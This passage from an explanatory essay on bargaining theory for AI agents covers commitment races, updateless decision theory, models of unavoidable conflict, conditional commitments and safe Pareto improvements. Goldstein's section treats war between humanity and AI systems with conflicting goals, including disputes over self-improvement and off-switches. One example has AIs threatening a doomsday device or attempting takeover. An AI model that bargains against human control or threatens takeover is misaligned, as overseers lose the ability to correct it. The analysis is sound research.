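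Even a flawless standard would work only if agents were willing to use it. Bob could agree that 50 is the ROSE value and still demand 60 because he expects Alice to yield. For this reason, DiGiovanni isn't especially excited about searching for more attractive symmetric solutions. He would rather work on agents' incentives to reject every symmetric bargain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one advantage of safe Pareto improvements is that they don't require agents to agree on what is fair.

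### Whether updatelessness ends the race

Updateless agents keep to the policy they would have wanted before learning certain facts. The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, someone asks Alice for $100. If it lands tails, that person gives her $1,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100). Once Alice sees heads, paying only loses her $100. An ordinary agent would therefore want to commit to paying before the toss, whereas an updateless agent pays even without a prior commitment.

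If agents can do this, they may have no need to race. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless someone punishes it just for knowing something, and that punishing it should only hurt the punisher. For example, Alice would gain nothing from her clause against opponents who look at her program if she knew that looking wouldn't change what Bob does.

DiGiovanni replies that two agents who both disregard each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Suppose each initially thought there was a 30% chance that the other would insist on 60, which made insisting the better gamble. Each then reads the other's program and learns that the other will insist. An ordinary agent would now concede and get 40, but two updateless agents keep to their policies and get 10.

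Abram Demski, who has worked on updateless decision theories, describes the difficulty as a conflict between two things an updateless agent wants. It wants to settle its policy first, so that others have to adapt to it, but it also wants to know how they will adapt. Two such agents can't both get what they want. Each tries to decide before it has learned anything about the other, so they end up competing to decide with the least information.

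*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, by Martín Soto (2024), describes a basic trade-off. Learning helps an agent respond well to the world, but it also lets others influence the agent if its choices depend on what it learns about them. A partly updateless agent would disregard only some kinds of information, but it would have to choose which kinds using the beliefs it has at that point, and another agent might choose differently. Soto thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate.

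He also questions the argument that a superintelligence would be clever enough to avoid all this. It is usually sensible to assume that a superintelligence can solve problems that seem impossible to us. But as an agent gets better at game theory, the agents it has to predict may improve too, so its most important problem doesn't necessarily become easier.

One commenter answered that agents should choose their decision theory with these dangers in mind. A good decision theory would never leave its user worse off for knowing something, and would give other agents no reason to avoid learning about its user. An agent using it first looks for a joint policy that both sides consider best. If they can't agree on one, the agent limits the other side's average payoff to slightly less than the other side would have got under the policy the agent considers best. In the 40/60 game, suppose Alice thinks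 they should toss a coin for the larger share, which is worth 50 to each on average. If she learns that Bob always demands 60, she yields just under 80% of the time. Bob then gets less on average than he would have from the coin toss, and Alice is no worse off for having learned about him.

This is Yudkowsky's rejection rule built into a general design, and it answers the worry about hurried commitments fairly well. But it doesn't settle whose idea of fairness the incentives should favour. Soto replied that Bob can also penalise any standard of fairness that is too far from his own. Alice's and Bob's policies then give each of them a reason to adopt the other's standard, though each would prefer the other to adapt. Soto also argued that only a completely updateless agent could be sure of never wanting to bind itself in advance, and he considers complete updatelessness a bad idea.

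Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outdo the others. Soto accepts that they could all bargain this way, but asks why they would be likely to. Wanting a policy that doesn't reward such attempts is itself a view about fairness, and agents with different starting beliefs might not share it. Yudkowsky has since agreed that there is a structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve. He says he was describing properties that a solution should have, without claiming he could derive one from first principles.

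### Why fair demands may still be common

Agents can have good reasons to demand a fair share without expecting everyone else to do so. One, mentioned earlier, is that fair demands are more widely accepted. Another, which DiGiovanni points out, is that evolution tends to favour agents that value symmetric fairness for its own sake. An updateless agent that stakes everything on its starting beliefs may also be like a gambler who bets the whole bankroll whenever the odds look good. Soto suggests that more cautious agents could outlast it, but notes that they might lose most of their resources to exploitation.

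Kokotajlo, who raised the problem of commitment races, is fairly hopeful for a related reason. Bullying works when most agents give in to whoever has committed, but he thinks real agents will probably have learned or inherited defences against exploitation. He expects AGIs to handle these situations better than people do, though he still considers the risk serious enough to be one of his main priorities. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less hopeful, because AGIs that learn how to bargain from people, or defer to them, may be no better at it than people are.

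Suppose 90% of agents would accept a fair demand of 50 and the rest would fight, with a fight worth 10 to the agent making the demand. Demanding 50 is then worth 46 on average, and demanding 60 is better only if more than 72% of agents would accept it. If a fight is instead worth −140, demanding 50 is worth 31 on average, and more than 85.5% of agents would have to accept 60 for it to be better. An agent that thinks many others insist on fairness will therefore make a fair demand itself, especially when a fight would be disastrous, and this makes fair demands safer for other agents too.

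The same reasoning can support a high demand. Alice may reason that Bob has committed to refusing anything unfair, so she should ask for no more than half. But if Bob has committed to 60, she can likewise reason that she should ask for no more than 40. An agent that expects others to think like this has a reason to commit to 60. As DiGiovanni points out, insisting on a fair share is also a gamble, because some counterparts may already have committed to demanding more. If a fight is worth 10 to an agent, it should settle for 40 instead of insisting on 50 when it thinks more than a quarter of its counterparts have committed to 60.

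## Models in which conflict cannot be avoided

Nobody fights in two of the 40/60 game's three equilibria, so conflict isn't inevitable there. But economists and political scientists have built models in which every equilibrium carries some chance of conflict. Each of these results depends on a particular assumption, and whether it applies to AI bargainers depends on whether that assumption would hold for them.

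Clifton lists the assumptions that could do this, in an appendix that classifies the causes of costly conflict between agents who maximise expected utility. According to an informal argument there, a game can have only inefficient equilibria if at least one of these obstacles is present:

- The agents have private information that they can't or won't disclose.
- They can't commit to a cooperative outcome.
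- The contested good is indivisible, and they can't randomize over who gets it.

Rational agents can also fight when none of these obstacles exists, though they could then have avoided conflict. They may settle on an inefficient equilibrium when a better one is available, which Clifton thinks unlikely. They may fail to reach an equilibrium at all, as the two stubborn programs do in the Scheduling Game. Or one may refuse to cooperate because it fears being punished for trying. For example, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might always defect because it suspects that its counterpart punishes programs that return cooperation but not those that always defect. Clifton finds this implausible too, but rationality alone doesn't rule it out.

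### Secret strength

Suppose Alice and Bob contest 100 units, and each is strong or weak with equal chance. Each knows only its own strength. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 units. A strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two sides of equal strength each win half the time. Fighting costs each side c units.

A strong side doesn't know whether it faces an equal or a weaker opponent, so it expects (50 + 80)/2 − c = 65 − c from a fight, where c is the cost of fighting. A weak side expects (50 + 20)/2 − c = 35 − c. If both could prove their strength, they could split the resource according to their chances of winning, 50–50 between equals and 80–20 otherwise. A strong side would then get 65 on average and a weak side 35, and both would avoid the cost of fighting.

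If the sides cannot prove their strength, this scheme fails because a weak side that claims to be strong also gets 65 on average. Any other scheme that always ends in peace has a similar problem. A weak side can act exactly as a strong side would, and if nobody ever fights, its share depends only on how it acts. Weak and strong Alice must therefore expect the same share, and so must weak and strong Bob. Strong Alice will refuse an average share below 65 − c, and so will strong Bob. Alice's and Bob's average shares must then add up to at least 130 − 2c, which is more than the 100 available whenever c is below 15. In that case, no mediator, lottery or bargaining protocol can guarantee peace.

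Some schemes still do better than others. Suppose c is 10, two sides that both claim strength always fight, a side that claims strength gets 70 against one that admits weakness, and two sides that admit weakness split evenly. A weak side that is honest gets 40 on average. If it lies, it gets 70 half the time and fights a strong opponent for an expected 10 the other half, which also averages 40, so it gains nothing by lying. A strong side gets 55 on average, the same as it would get by fighting. Under this scheme, a quarter of all encounters end in war. The table gives the lowest chance of war that any scheme can achieve.

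| Cost of fighting to each side | What a strong side expects from fighting | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 50 or less | 0% |
| 14 | 51 | 6% |
| 12 | 53 | 17% |
| 10 | 55 | 25% |
| 5 | 60 | 63% |

In this model, less destructive wars are harder to prevent. If war would be destructive enough, the sides can avoid it even when their strength is secret, because two strong sides would each accept half.

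Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about trade in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, and trade might or might not benefit them, no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure ensures that they trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. But if both know that there is a gain from trade, a fixed price can solve the problem. For instance, a price of 50 works if the seller never values the good above 40 and the buyer never values it below 60. Alice and Bob can't use this solution because, although they know that peace saves them 2c, no fixed division satisfies both of them when both are strong.

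Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay applied this reasoning to war, looking for conclusions that hold whatever the rules of the negotiation. Whether war can be avoided depends heavily on what the two sides keep secret. If Alice and Bob know that their chances of winning are even and hide only how much a war would harm them, a 50–50 split satisfies both. Secrets about strength make agreement harder because they affect what each side can expect to win.

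The result also assumes that the agents are in equilibrium. If Alice and Bob were both strong, and each was sure of the other's strength without good reason, each would expect only 50 − c from a fight and would accept half. Unjustified certainty can therefore prevent a conflict that would occur if both agents judged the odds accurately.

### Peace that nobody can promise

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight because they can't commit to keeping a settlement. This is Fearon's other main cause of war. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* discusses how a change in relative power can create this problem.

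Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. Each side loses 10 units in a war, and a war today decides the division for both days. Alice would win today with probability 80%, but Bob is growing stronger, and by tomorrow her chance will be 20%. If she attacks now, she expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If she waits, the most Bob can give her today is all 100 units. Tomorrow he can fight for an expected 80 − 10 = 70, so she can expect at most 30. Waiting would give her at most 130 in total, so she attacks.

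Both would prefer a deal that gave Alice 160 over the two days and Bob 40, since he expects only 30 from the war. But Bob would have to leave her at least 60 tomorrow, when he could expect 70 from fighting rather than the 40 he would get under the deal. If he could commit today to that split, there would be no war. War would also be avoidable if the shift in their chances of winning were smaller. For example, if Alice's chance today were only 50%, attacking would be worth 90 to her, and Bob could easily give her more than that. War becomes unavoidable only when today's concessions can't make up for what the declining side will lose.

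Indivisible goods cause a similar difficulty. In Clifton's example, two countries contest a holy site that they can't divide. Suppose each values the site at 100, has an even chance of winning a war over it, and would lose 10 from the war itself, so each expects 40 from fighting. A country asked to give up the site for nothing in return would rather fight. Both would prefer a coin toss to war, since the toss is worth 50 to each. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and again prefers to fight, so randomizing doesn't help much unless the countries can commit to accepting the result.

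### Commitments that sometimes hold

These examples suggest that agents with better ways to commit would fight less, but in some models the power to commit makes conflict unavoidable. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) was the first paper to formalize Schelling's ideas about commitment. In its model, two bargainers each announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Sometimes the loss would be so large that backing down is not an option.

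Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, restates this model with one small change to what happens when both back down. Each bargainer faces a prohibitive cost of backing down with probability q and no cost otherwise. If only one backs down, it gets what the other's demand leaves over. If both do, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. If neither does, both get nothing. Dutta proves that for q below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

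An example with q at 20% shows why a fair split doesn't last. Suppose Alice and Bob are both expected to demand 50, but Alice demands 65 instead. If Bob is free to back down, he will. Conceding brings him 35 if Alice holds firm and 42.5 if she also concedes, and she will be stuck only 20% of the time. If Alice is free to back down, she does so too, and gets 50 if Bob is stuck or 57.5 if he concedes. If she is stuck, she gets 65 unless Bob is stuck as well. She averages about 55, which is better than the 50 from a fair split, because she can usually retreat from the higher demand. But that demand also creates a 4% chance that both are stuck and get nothing.

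When bargainers are more likely to be stuck, they stand to lose more from the gamble, and agreement without any risk becomes possible again. It still isn't guaranteed. Dutta finds that for every q strictly between 0 and 1, the model has an equilibrium in which the bargainers disagree with probability q².

### When grabbing everything is the only rational choice

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, concluded that negotiators can fail to agree even when their rationality and the size of the surplus are common knowledge. The best-known version of their argument, from 2008, makes a stronger claim than Crawford's because it doesn't require the assumption that the bargainers are in equilibrium.

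Suppose Alice and Bob will split 100 units evenly if neither is committed. Before bargaining, each can give up a small amount to try to commit to a demand. Neither can observe the other's attempt before making its own. An attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever the demand. If only one is committed, the other accepts whatever that demand leaves. If both are committed to incompatible demands, both get nothing.

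The argument proceeds by eliminating choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does:

1. Trying to commit to 50 or less is worse than waiting. Alice gets 50 from an uncommitted Bob anyway, and if he has committed to more than half, she does better by remaining free to yield. Waiting also saves her the cost.
2. The remaining commitments are all above 50, so any two of them clash. Alice may then as well try for all 100, since a more modest demand wouldn't avoid a clash and would bring her less if Bob's attempt failed.
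3. Only waiting and trying for everything are left, and waiting is now worse as long as the cost is low enough.

To illustrate the last step, suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time and each reduces the payoff by 1 unit. The table gives average payoffs, with Alice's first.

| | Bob waits | Bob tries for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 50, 50 | 5, 94 |
| **Alice tries for everything** | 94, 5 | 8.5, 8.5 |

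Alice does better by trying for everything whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. Both attempts succeed 81% of the time (q² in general), and the resulting conflict leaves both with nothing. The bargainers have turned their problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each would give up the attempt if the other had to do the same.

This model comes closer than any other here to showing that rationality requires an agent to risk conflict. Alice only has to know that Bob is rational and follows the same reasoning. She doesn't have to guess what he will do, so DiGiovanni's doubts about whether AI bargainers would play an equilibrium don't weaken the result. However, his agents, unlike those in this model, can make fully credible conditional commitments.

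If attempts to commit never fail, waiting is no longer always worse than trying, because Alice gains nothing by trying to commit when Bob is sure to have committed to demanding everything. There are then three possible outcomes. In two, one side gets the whole surplus. In the third, each side randomizes, and they are very likely to clash. For example, with an even split as the default and a cost of 1, each tries for everything with probability 98%, so they clash about 96% of the time.

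The elimination argument works for very reliable commitments only if their cost is very low. With an even split as the default, the cost has to be below 50q(1 − q), which is 4.5 units when attempts succeed 90% of the time but only about half a unit when they succeed 99% of the time. Miettinen concedes in the survey *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022) that almost perfect commitment power seems as unlikely as perfect commitment power.

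The result also depends on a demand that leaves the other side with nothing to lose. When Bob has committed to all 100 units, Alice gets nothing whether she yields or fights, so she risks nothing by trying to commit. In the 40/60 game, an agent gets 40 if it yields and only 10 if it fights. If uncommitted agents in that game split evenly, and trying to commit to 60 takes almost nothing from an agent's payoff, then trying is better than waiting whatever the opponent does only if attempts succeed less than a quarter of the time, which keeps the chance of a fight below about 6%. If commitments are more reliable than that, waiting is better against an opponent who tries to commit, and conflict is no longer inevitable.

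### What later models changed

Much of the later work tests how sensitive the 2008 result is to its assumptions. Miettinen reports that in separate papers by Li and by Chung and Wood, one bargainer sees the other's attempt to commit before deciding whether to make its own. The first mover then leaves the second a share large enough that trying to commit isn't worth the risk of losing it, and the conflict disappears. The second mover needs to see exactly how much the first has demanded, but not whether the commitment succeeded. Miettinen argues that the conflict can return if the second mover sees the demand with some noise.

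Dutta changes the assumption that an attempt is equally likely to succeed whatever the demand. After the demands clash, both bargainers learn how much each would lose by backing down, and then decide whether to hold firm. Dutta's example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could tell in advance how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had more to lose by giving in, and the government backed down.

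If the cost in Dutta's model is either zero or prohibitive, disagreement remains possible. If it can take any value in between, and each side observes it almost perfectly, a greedier demand has a new disadvantage. It leaves less for the opponent, who becomes less willing to concede. Demanding everything is then never part of an equilibrium. Disagreement disappears altogether if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. (The exact condition is that their distribution first-order stochastically dominates the uniform one.)

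In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random, after which a bargainer can make a new one. The two sides still begin with incompatible demands, but they agree once a commitment lapses, so they lose time instead of the whole surplus. The final terms are more equal when commitments decay faster. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, outcomes similarly approach a generalised Nash bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero.

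When more than two parties bargain, whether they can avoid conflict depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg study groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. When agreement has to be unanimous, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the group is small enough. When a majority or supermajority is enough, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave a member that demands too much out of the winning coalition.

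Even among models of commitment, inevitable conflict is a special case. The bargainers must attempt their commitments without seeing each other's, the commitments must succeed or fail largely by chance, and they must last long enough to cause some loss. AI agents that lock in their policies early and verify them late might meet the first and third conditions. It is less clear why a well-designed software commitment would fail at random, though an agent might be unsure whether its counterpart could verify it in time.

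### Committing on condition that the other does

In the 2008 model, an unconditional commitment binds Alice whatever Bob has done. Suppose instead that she can submit a program that reads Bob's, waits if the two are identical, and otherwise tries for everything. If Bob submits the same program, both wait and get 50, but if he submits any other, he gets at most 8.5. The program is therefore a best reply to itself, and peace is an equilibrium again.

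Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). (A folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium.) Suppose all the agents know the payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can coordinate on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss they all see. Then any outcome they could reach together is an equilibrium outcome, provided it gives each agent at least what it could guarantee itself. These outcomes include efficient ones. Clifton relies on this theorem to argue that the list of obstacles is complete. If a game without private information has no efficient equilibrium, the agents must be unable either to make conditional commitments or to coordinate on a shared random signal.

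In the 40/60 game, Alice and Bob could both submit a program that tosses a public coin to decide who gets 60, and that demands 60 if the other program is different. Neither could gain by submitting something else, since the best reply to a demand of 60 gets only 40, and the coin toss gives each of them 50 on average. But it is also an equilibrium for both to submit a program that always gives Alice the 60, with the same punishment, or for both to submit one that always gives Bob the 60. If Alice submits the coin program and Bob submits the one that favours him, the programs don't match, so both demand 60, and Alice and Bob fight and get 10 each.

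The theorem thus shows that peace is possible but gives little indication of whether agents will achieve it. Conditional commitments even make it harder to choose an equilibrium, because they add many new ones to the two or three that the game had before. If agents choose different equilibria, the punishments that support each one also lead them to fight.

### Revealing strength on condition

Conditional commitments alone don't solve the problem of secret strength. Disclosure can help, and sometimes the possibility of it is enough. In what economists call unraveling, a strong side reveals its strength to get better terms, so its opponent takes silence as a sign of weakness, and neither strength nor weakness stays secret.

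Disclosure can fail to prevent conflict when proving one's strength would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove its army is strong by admitting inspectors. The inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the rival could then launch a sneak attack there. Without the inspection, the rival wouldn't risk attacking the wrong place. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and if the rival thought the country was unlikely enough to be strong, they go to war.

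To solve this, Di Giovanni and Clifton propose letting agents disclose conditionally. Each agent submits a device that reveals its private information only to agents whose devices would do the same and carry out an agreed plan. An agent that submits a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. The rival in the example would learn the weak point only after binding itself not to attack it.

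They prove that an outcome can occur in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and "interim individually rational". The second condition means that each agent, knowing only its own secret, expects at least what it could get if the others punished it without revealing theirs. Earlier results also required that no agent could gain by lying about its secret, but this is unnecessary here because the devices check what the agents reveal.

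In the example with 100 units, each device would reveal its owner's strength to a matching device and then split the resource 50–50 or 80–20. Against any other device it would reveal nothing and fight. On average, a strong side gets 65 by taking part and a weak side gets 35, and either would get c less by refusing. Peace is therefore an equilibrium however small c is. The unavoidable wars in the table came from the assumption that neither side could prove its strength.

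A device that cooperates only with an exact copy is fragile, so Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe programs that respond to how others behave. Each program simulates its counterpart to see whether it discloses and cooperates. To prevent an endless loop of simulations, each also cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can gain a little from this, at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if the probability is 1%.

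Two devices that cooperate on different plans can still clash, and Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents will need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about it. Their theorem removes private information as a reason why conflict must occur, but it does not resolve the disagreement over who gets 60.

### Whether AI agents would meet the conditions

Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time met the conditions for these theorems. An agent has to show that the code it has shared is the code that will govern its behaviour, but its counterpart may be able to read its private information from that code. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggested keeping strategy and private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't.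 Agents from different developers may also be unable to interpret each other's commitments, particularly if those commitments are implicit in the parameters of a neural network.

Clifton expects time pressure and costly verification, especially among early systems, which would make these conditions harder to meet. Partial progress might not help either, because more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats before those commitments are reliable enough to secure peace.

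However, verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a check on Alice and Bob catches a false claim of strength with probability v and never accuses an honest side, and each has committed to fight the other if it is caught lying. If a fight costs each side c, they can always settle peacefully when v is at least 1 − c/15. The check must catch at least one lie in three when c is 10, and two in three when c is 5. That a less reliable check is enough when fighting is costlier is encouraging, because the costliest conflicts matter most. This assumes that the agents agree on the scheme and that both can see how reliable the check is.

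### War between AI and humanity

The conditions are hardest to meet when one of the parties is human, since people can't submit readable programs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He argues that several standard causes of war would be unusually strong in this case, making war more likely, but he does not claim that war is inevitable.

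One cause of unavoidable conflict is disagreement about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of a contested 100 units, and both sides think their chances are even. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 52, and no split satisfies them both. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement, including that a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory, that the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and that they may analyse the same evidence differently. People may also be so sure of controlling AI systems that they don't consider bargaining with them. A human leader who is certain of victory would demand at least 80 units, which an AI should refuse if it thinks its own chance of winning is above 25%.

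Goldstein's second cause is the growth of AI capabilities. If humanity expects AI systems to become much more powerful, it may want to attack while it can still win, as Alice does when Bob is about to overtake her. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power. He therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and measuring them better. But some of the most likely disputes would be over power itself, such as whether an AI may improve itself or whether people may keep an off-switch, and a compromise on either changes what each side can demand next.

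Goldstein's strongest argument that war is unavoidable is that a large enough shift in power leaves no peaceful equilibrium. The argument fails if the AI can credibly bind its future self, or its successors, to today's settlement. AI systems may eventually be better at making such commitments than states are, but people would need to verify them, and we can't yet read an AI system's goals from its code.

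Goldstein also worries that a war would escalate, because AI and humanity would have few shared conventions for limiting it. Human armies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither. In his example game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but in Clifton's taxonomy it is a failure to coordinate, since mutual restraint is already an equilibrium. To keep such a war limited, the two sides would need a reason to expect restraint from each other, but not a binding treaty. Goldstein suggests that people could help create that expectation, for example by giving AI systems their own territory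 with a border that both sides recognise.

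## Whether incompatible demands must end in costly conflict

Two sides that fight a limited war haven't settled their dispute, but they lose much less than they would in a total one. Single combat limits the fighting further, because two champions fight while the armies stand by, and the losing side gives up the prize. The two sides' demands are as incompatible as before, but the clash does far less damage. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions single combat as a historical precedent for what AI bargainers might do, but notes that the comparison has important limits.

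Agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Formally, an SPI is a rule f that turns any pair of strategies p into a new pair f(p). For every p the agents might have started with, each agent must get at least as much from f(p) as from p, and for some p at least one agent must get more.

The condition has to hold for every p because Alice and Bob may disagree about what would happen otherwise. If each is sure that the other will yield, each expects 60, so neither will agree to toss a coin for the larger share, which is worth only 50. But both could accept a simulated war, since an agent whose opponent yields loses nothing by it.

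The guarantee compares f(p) with p for the same p, so it doesn't cover agents who demand more because they know a clash will harm them less.

### Surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of this idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" for it in a blog post a year later, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) then developed the more general theory of SPIs.

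*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has already told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in.

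Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales, his agent refuses 30% of threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails. Bob loses $150 on average from threats she carries out if she threatens to run advertisements, and nothing if she threatens to burn money instead. Alice is no worse off burning money, because she still gets the market 70% of the time and wastes the same $30 on average.

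But Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Bob could give her one by having his agent treat the burning of $100 as seriously as an advertising campaign that costs her $101. If Alice isn't sure that the agent cares about burned money, Bob might need a larger markup to compensate her for the risk. Alternatively, the agent could give in to threats of advertising slightly less often. But if Alice then failed to understand the surrogate goal and threatened to run advertisements, she would face an agent less willing to give in than Bob had originally wanted.

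Bob could instead commit his agent to refusing every threat, but that would hurt Alice's bargaining position, and she might commit to her threat before she learned of his policy. He could also pay her in advance to leave him alone, but then he would have to guess how likely she was to threaten him and how much her restraint was worth. A surrogate goal requires no such estimate, but Alice has to believe that the agent holds it. If she suspects that the agent will ignore burned money, she will go back to the advertisements.

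### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's programs can achieve something similar without new goals. In the version that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe, Alice starts with a default program, which is whatever she would have submitted anyway, and builds a renegotiation program around it. Her program then does the following:

1. Check whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, do what the default would do against it.
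2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two defaults met.
3. Look up the improvement on that outcome that Alice's program proposes, and the one that Bob's proposes.
4. If the proposals match, carry out Alice's part of the improvement. Otherwise, do what her default would have done against his.

In an example from DiGiovanni, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. Renegotiation programs built around these defaults would still demand 50% and 80%, but both would propose that, if the demands clash, each side attempts a takeover without a doomsday device. The AIs would still disagree and fight, but the fight would be less destructive.

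An agent loses nothing by adding this kind of renegotiation if it is certain that others won't punish it for doing so. If its counterpart accepts the same improvement, the agent does at least as well as it would have with its default, and otherwise it does equally well.

The proposals must match, though. After a clash in the 40/60 game, Alice might propose a 60–40 split while Bob proposes 40–60. Their programs would then return to their defaults and fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the original disagreement one step later.

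### Token games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study another method in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players first commit to base their actions in the real game on the result of another game, which they play with tokens that have no value of their own. The paper's example is a version of Chicken in which Bob has an extra option, to concede. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

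| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Bob would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving always gives him more. But conceding creates 8 units in total, more than any other outcome, and the players can share them if they can commit to payments. So each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and then do what they agreed to do for that combination.

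| Alice's and Bob's tokens | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. No payoff falls, and the strategic situation stays the same: in both ordinary Chicken and the token game, Alice should dare if she thinks the chance of Bob daring is below 1/6. The players could instead have agreed never to crash and to get 3 each if both dared. But daring would then have been at least as good as swerving whatever the other player did, so they would probably have dared more often.

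Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games the same way if, once both players have ruled out options that are always worse, the games differ only by this kind of rescaling. If that is right, Alice and Bob can both prefer the token game even if each expects to win.

No such token game exists for the 40/60 game, even with payments. The two efficient splits already use all 100 units, so one agent's payoff of 40 or 60 can't rise without the other's falling. The new payoffs must be a linear function of the old ones, so if 40 and 60 stay the same, 10 must too.

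Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a certificate for whatever would otherwise be wasted. Alice and Bob would commit to dividing the real resource peacefully whatever the tokens show, and then to making payments so that each ends up with what the tokens would have given it. If both tokens demand 60, each player keeps 10 and the certificate holder gets the remaining 80 units. If both demand 40, the holder gets 20. An outsider who expects them to play the equilibrium with random demands would value the certificate at 0.16 × 80 + 0.36 × 20 = 20 units. If Alice and Bob sell it for that price and split the proceeds, each gets 10 more than it would have without the sale, whatever the tokens demand. They average 50 instead of 40 and nothing is wasted, though the outsider may lose on the purchase.

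The sale must not change how the bargainers play. So they can't make any other commitments before it, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also can't learn the price until they have played.

To see how widely their methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 options, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 1.

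| What the players can commit to | Share of games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game in which they can also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments between them | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but in 33% of all games the only improvements they allow benefit just one player. In another 8%, both players can gain but prefer different SPIs, so they would have to bargain over which to use. The model also assumes players can pay each other any amount without loss. Most random games look nothing like a dispute over territory or computing power, so the 46% figure isn't an estimate of how many AI conflicts a token game could prevent.

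The theory also doesn't explain why players would choose a token game over everything else they could do. A token game is better for both players than the ordinary game, but Alice may have a third option. If she delegates to an AI, for example, she could tell it to play as though crashing were harmless. She might expect Bob's delegate to swerve in response and prefer this to both the token game and ordinary Chicken. Oesterheld himself pointed out this "justification gap", as DiGiovanni recounts.

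One way to close the gap is to find an SPI that improves on any program an agent might choose. If Alice's best alternative is an aggressive program, she can then apply the SPI to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed their renegotiation programs for this purpose.

### A floor under the payoffs

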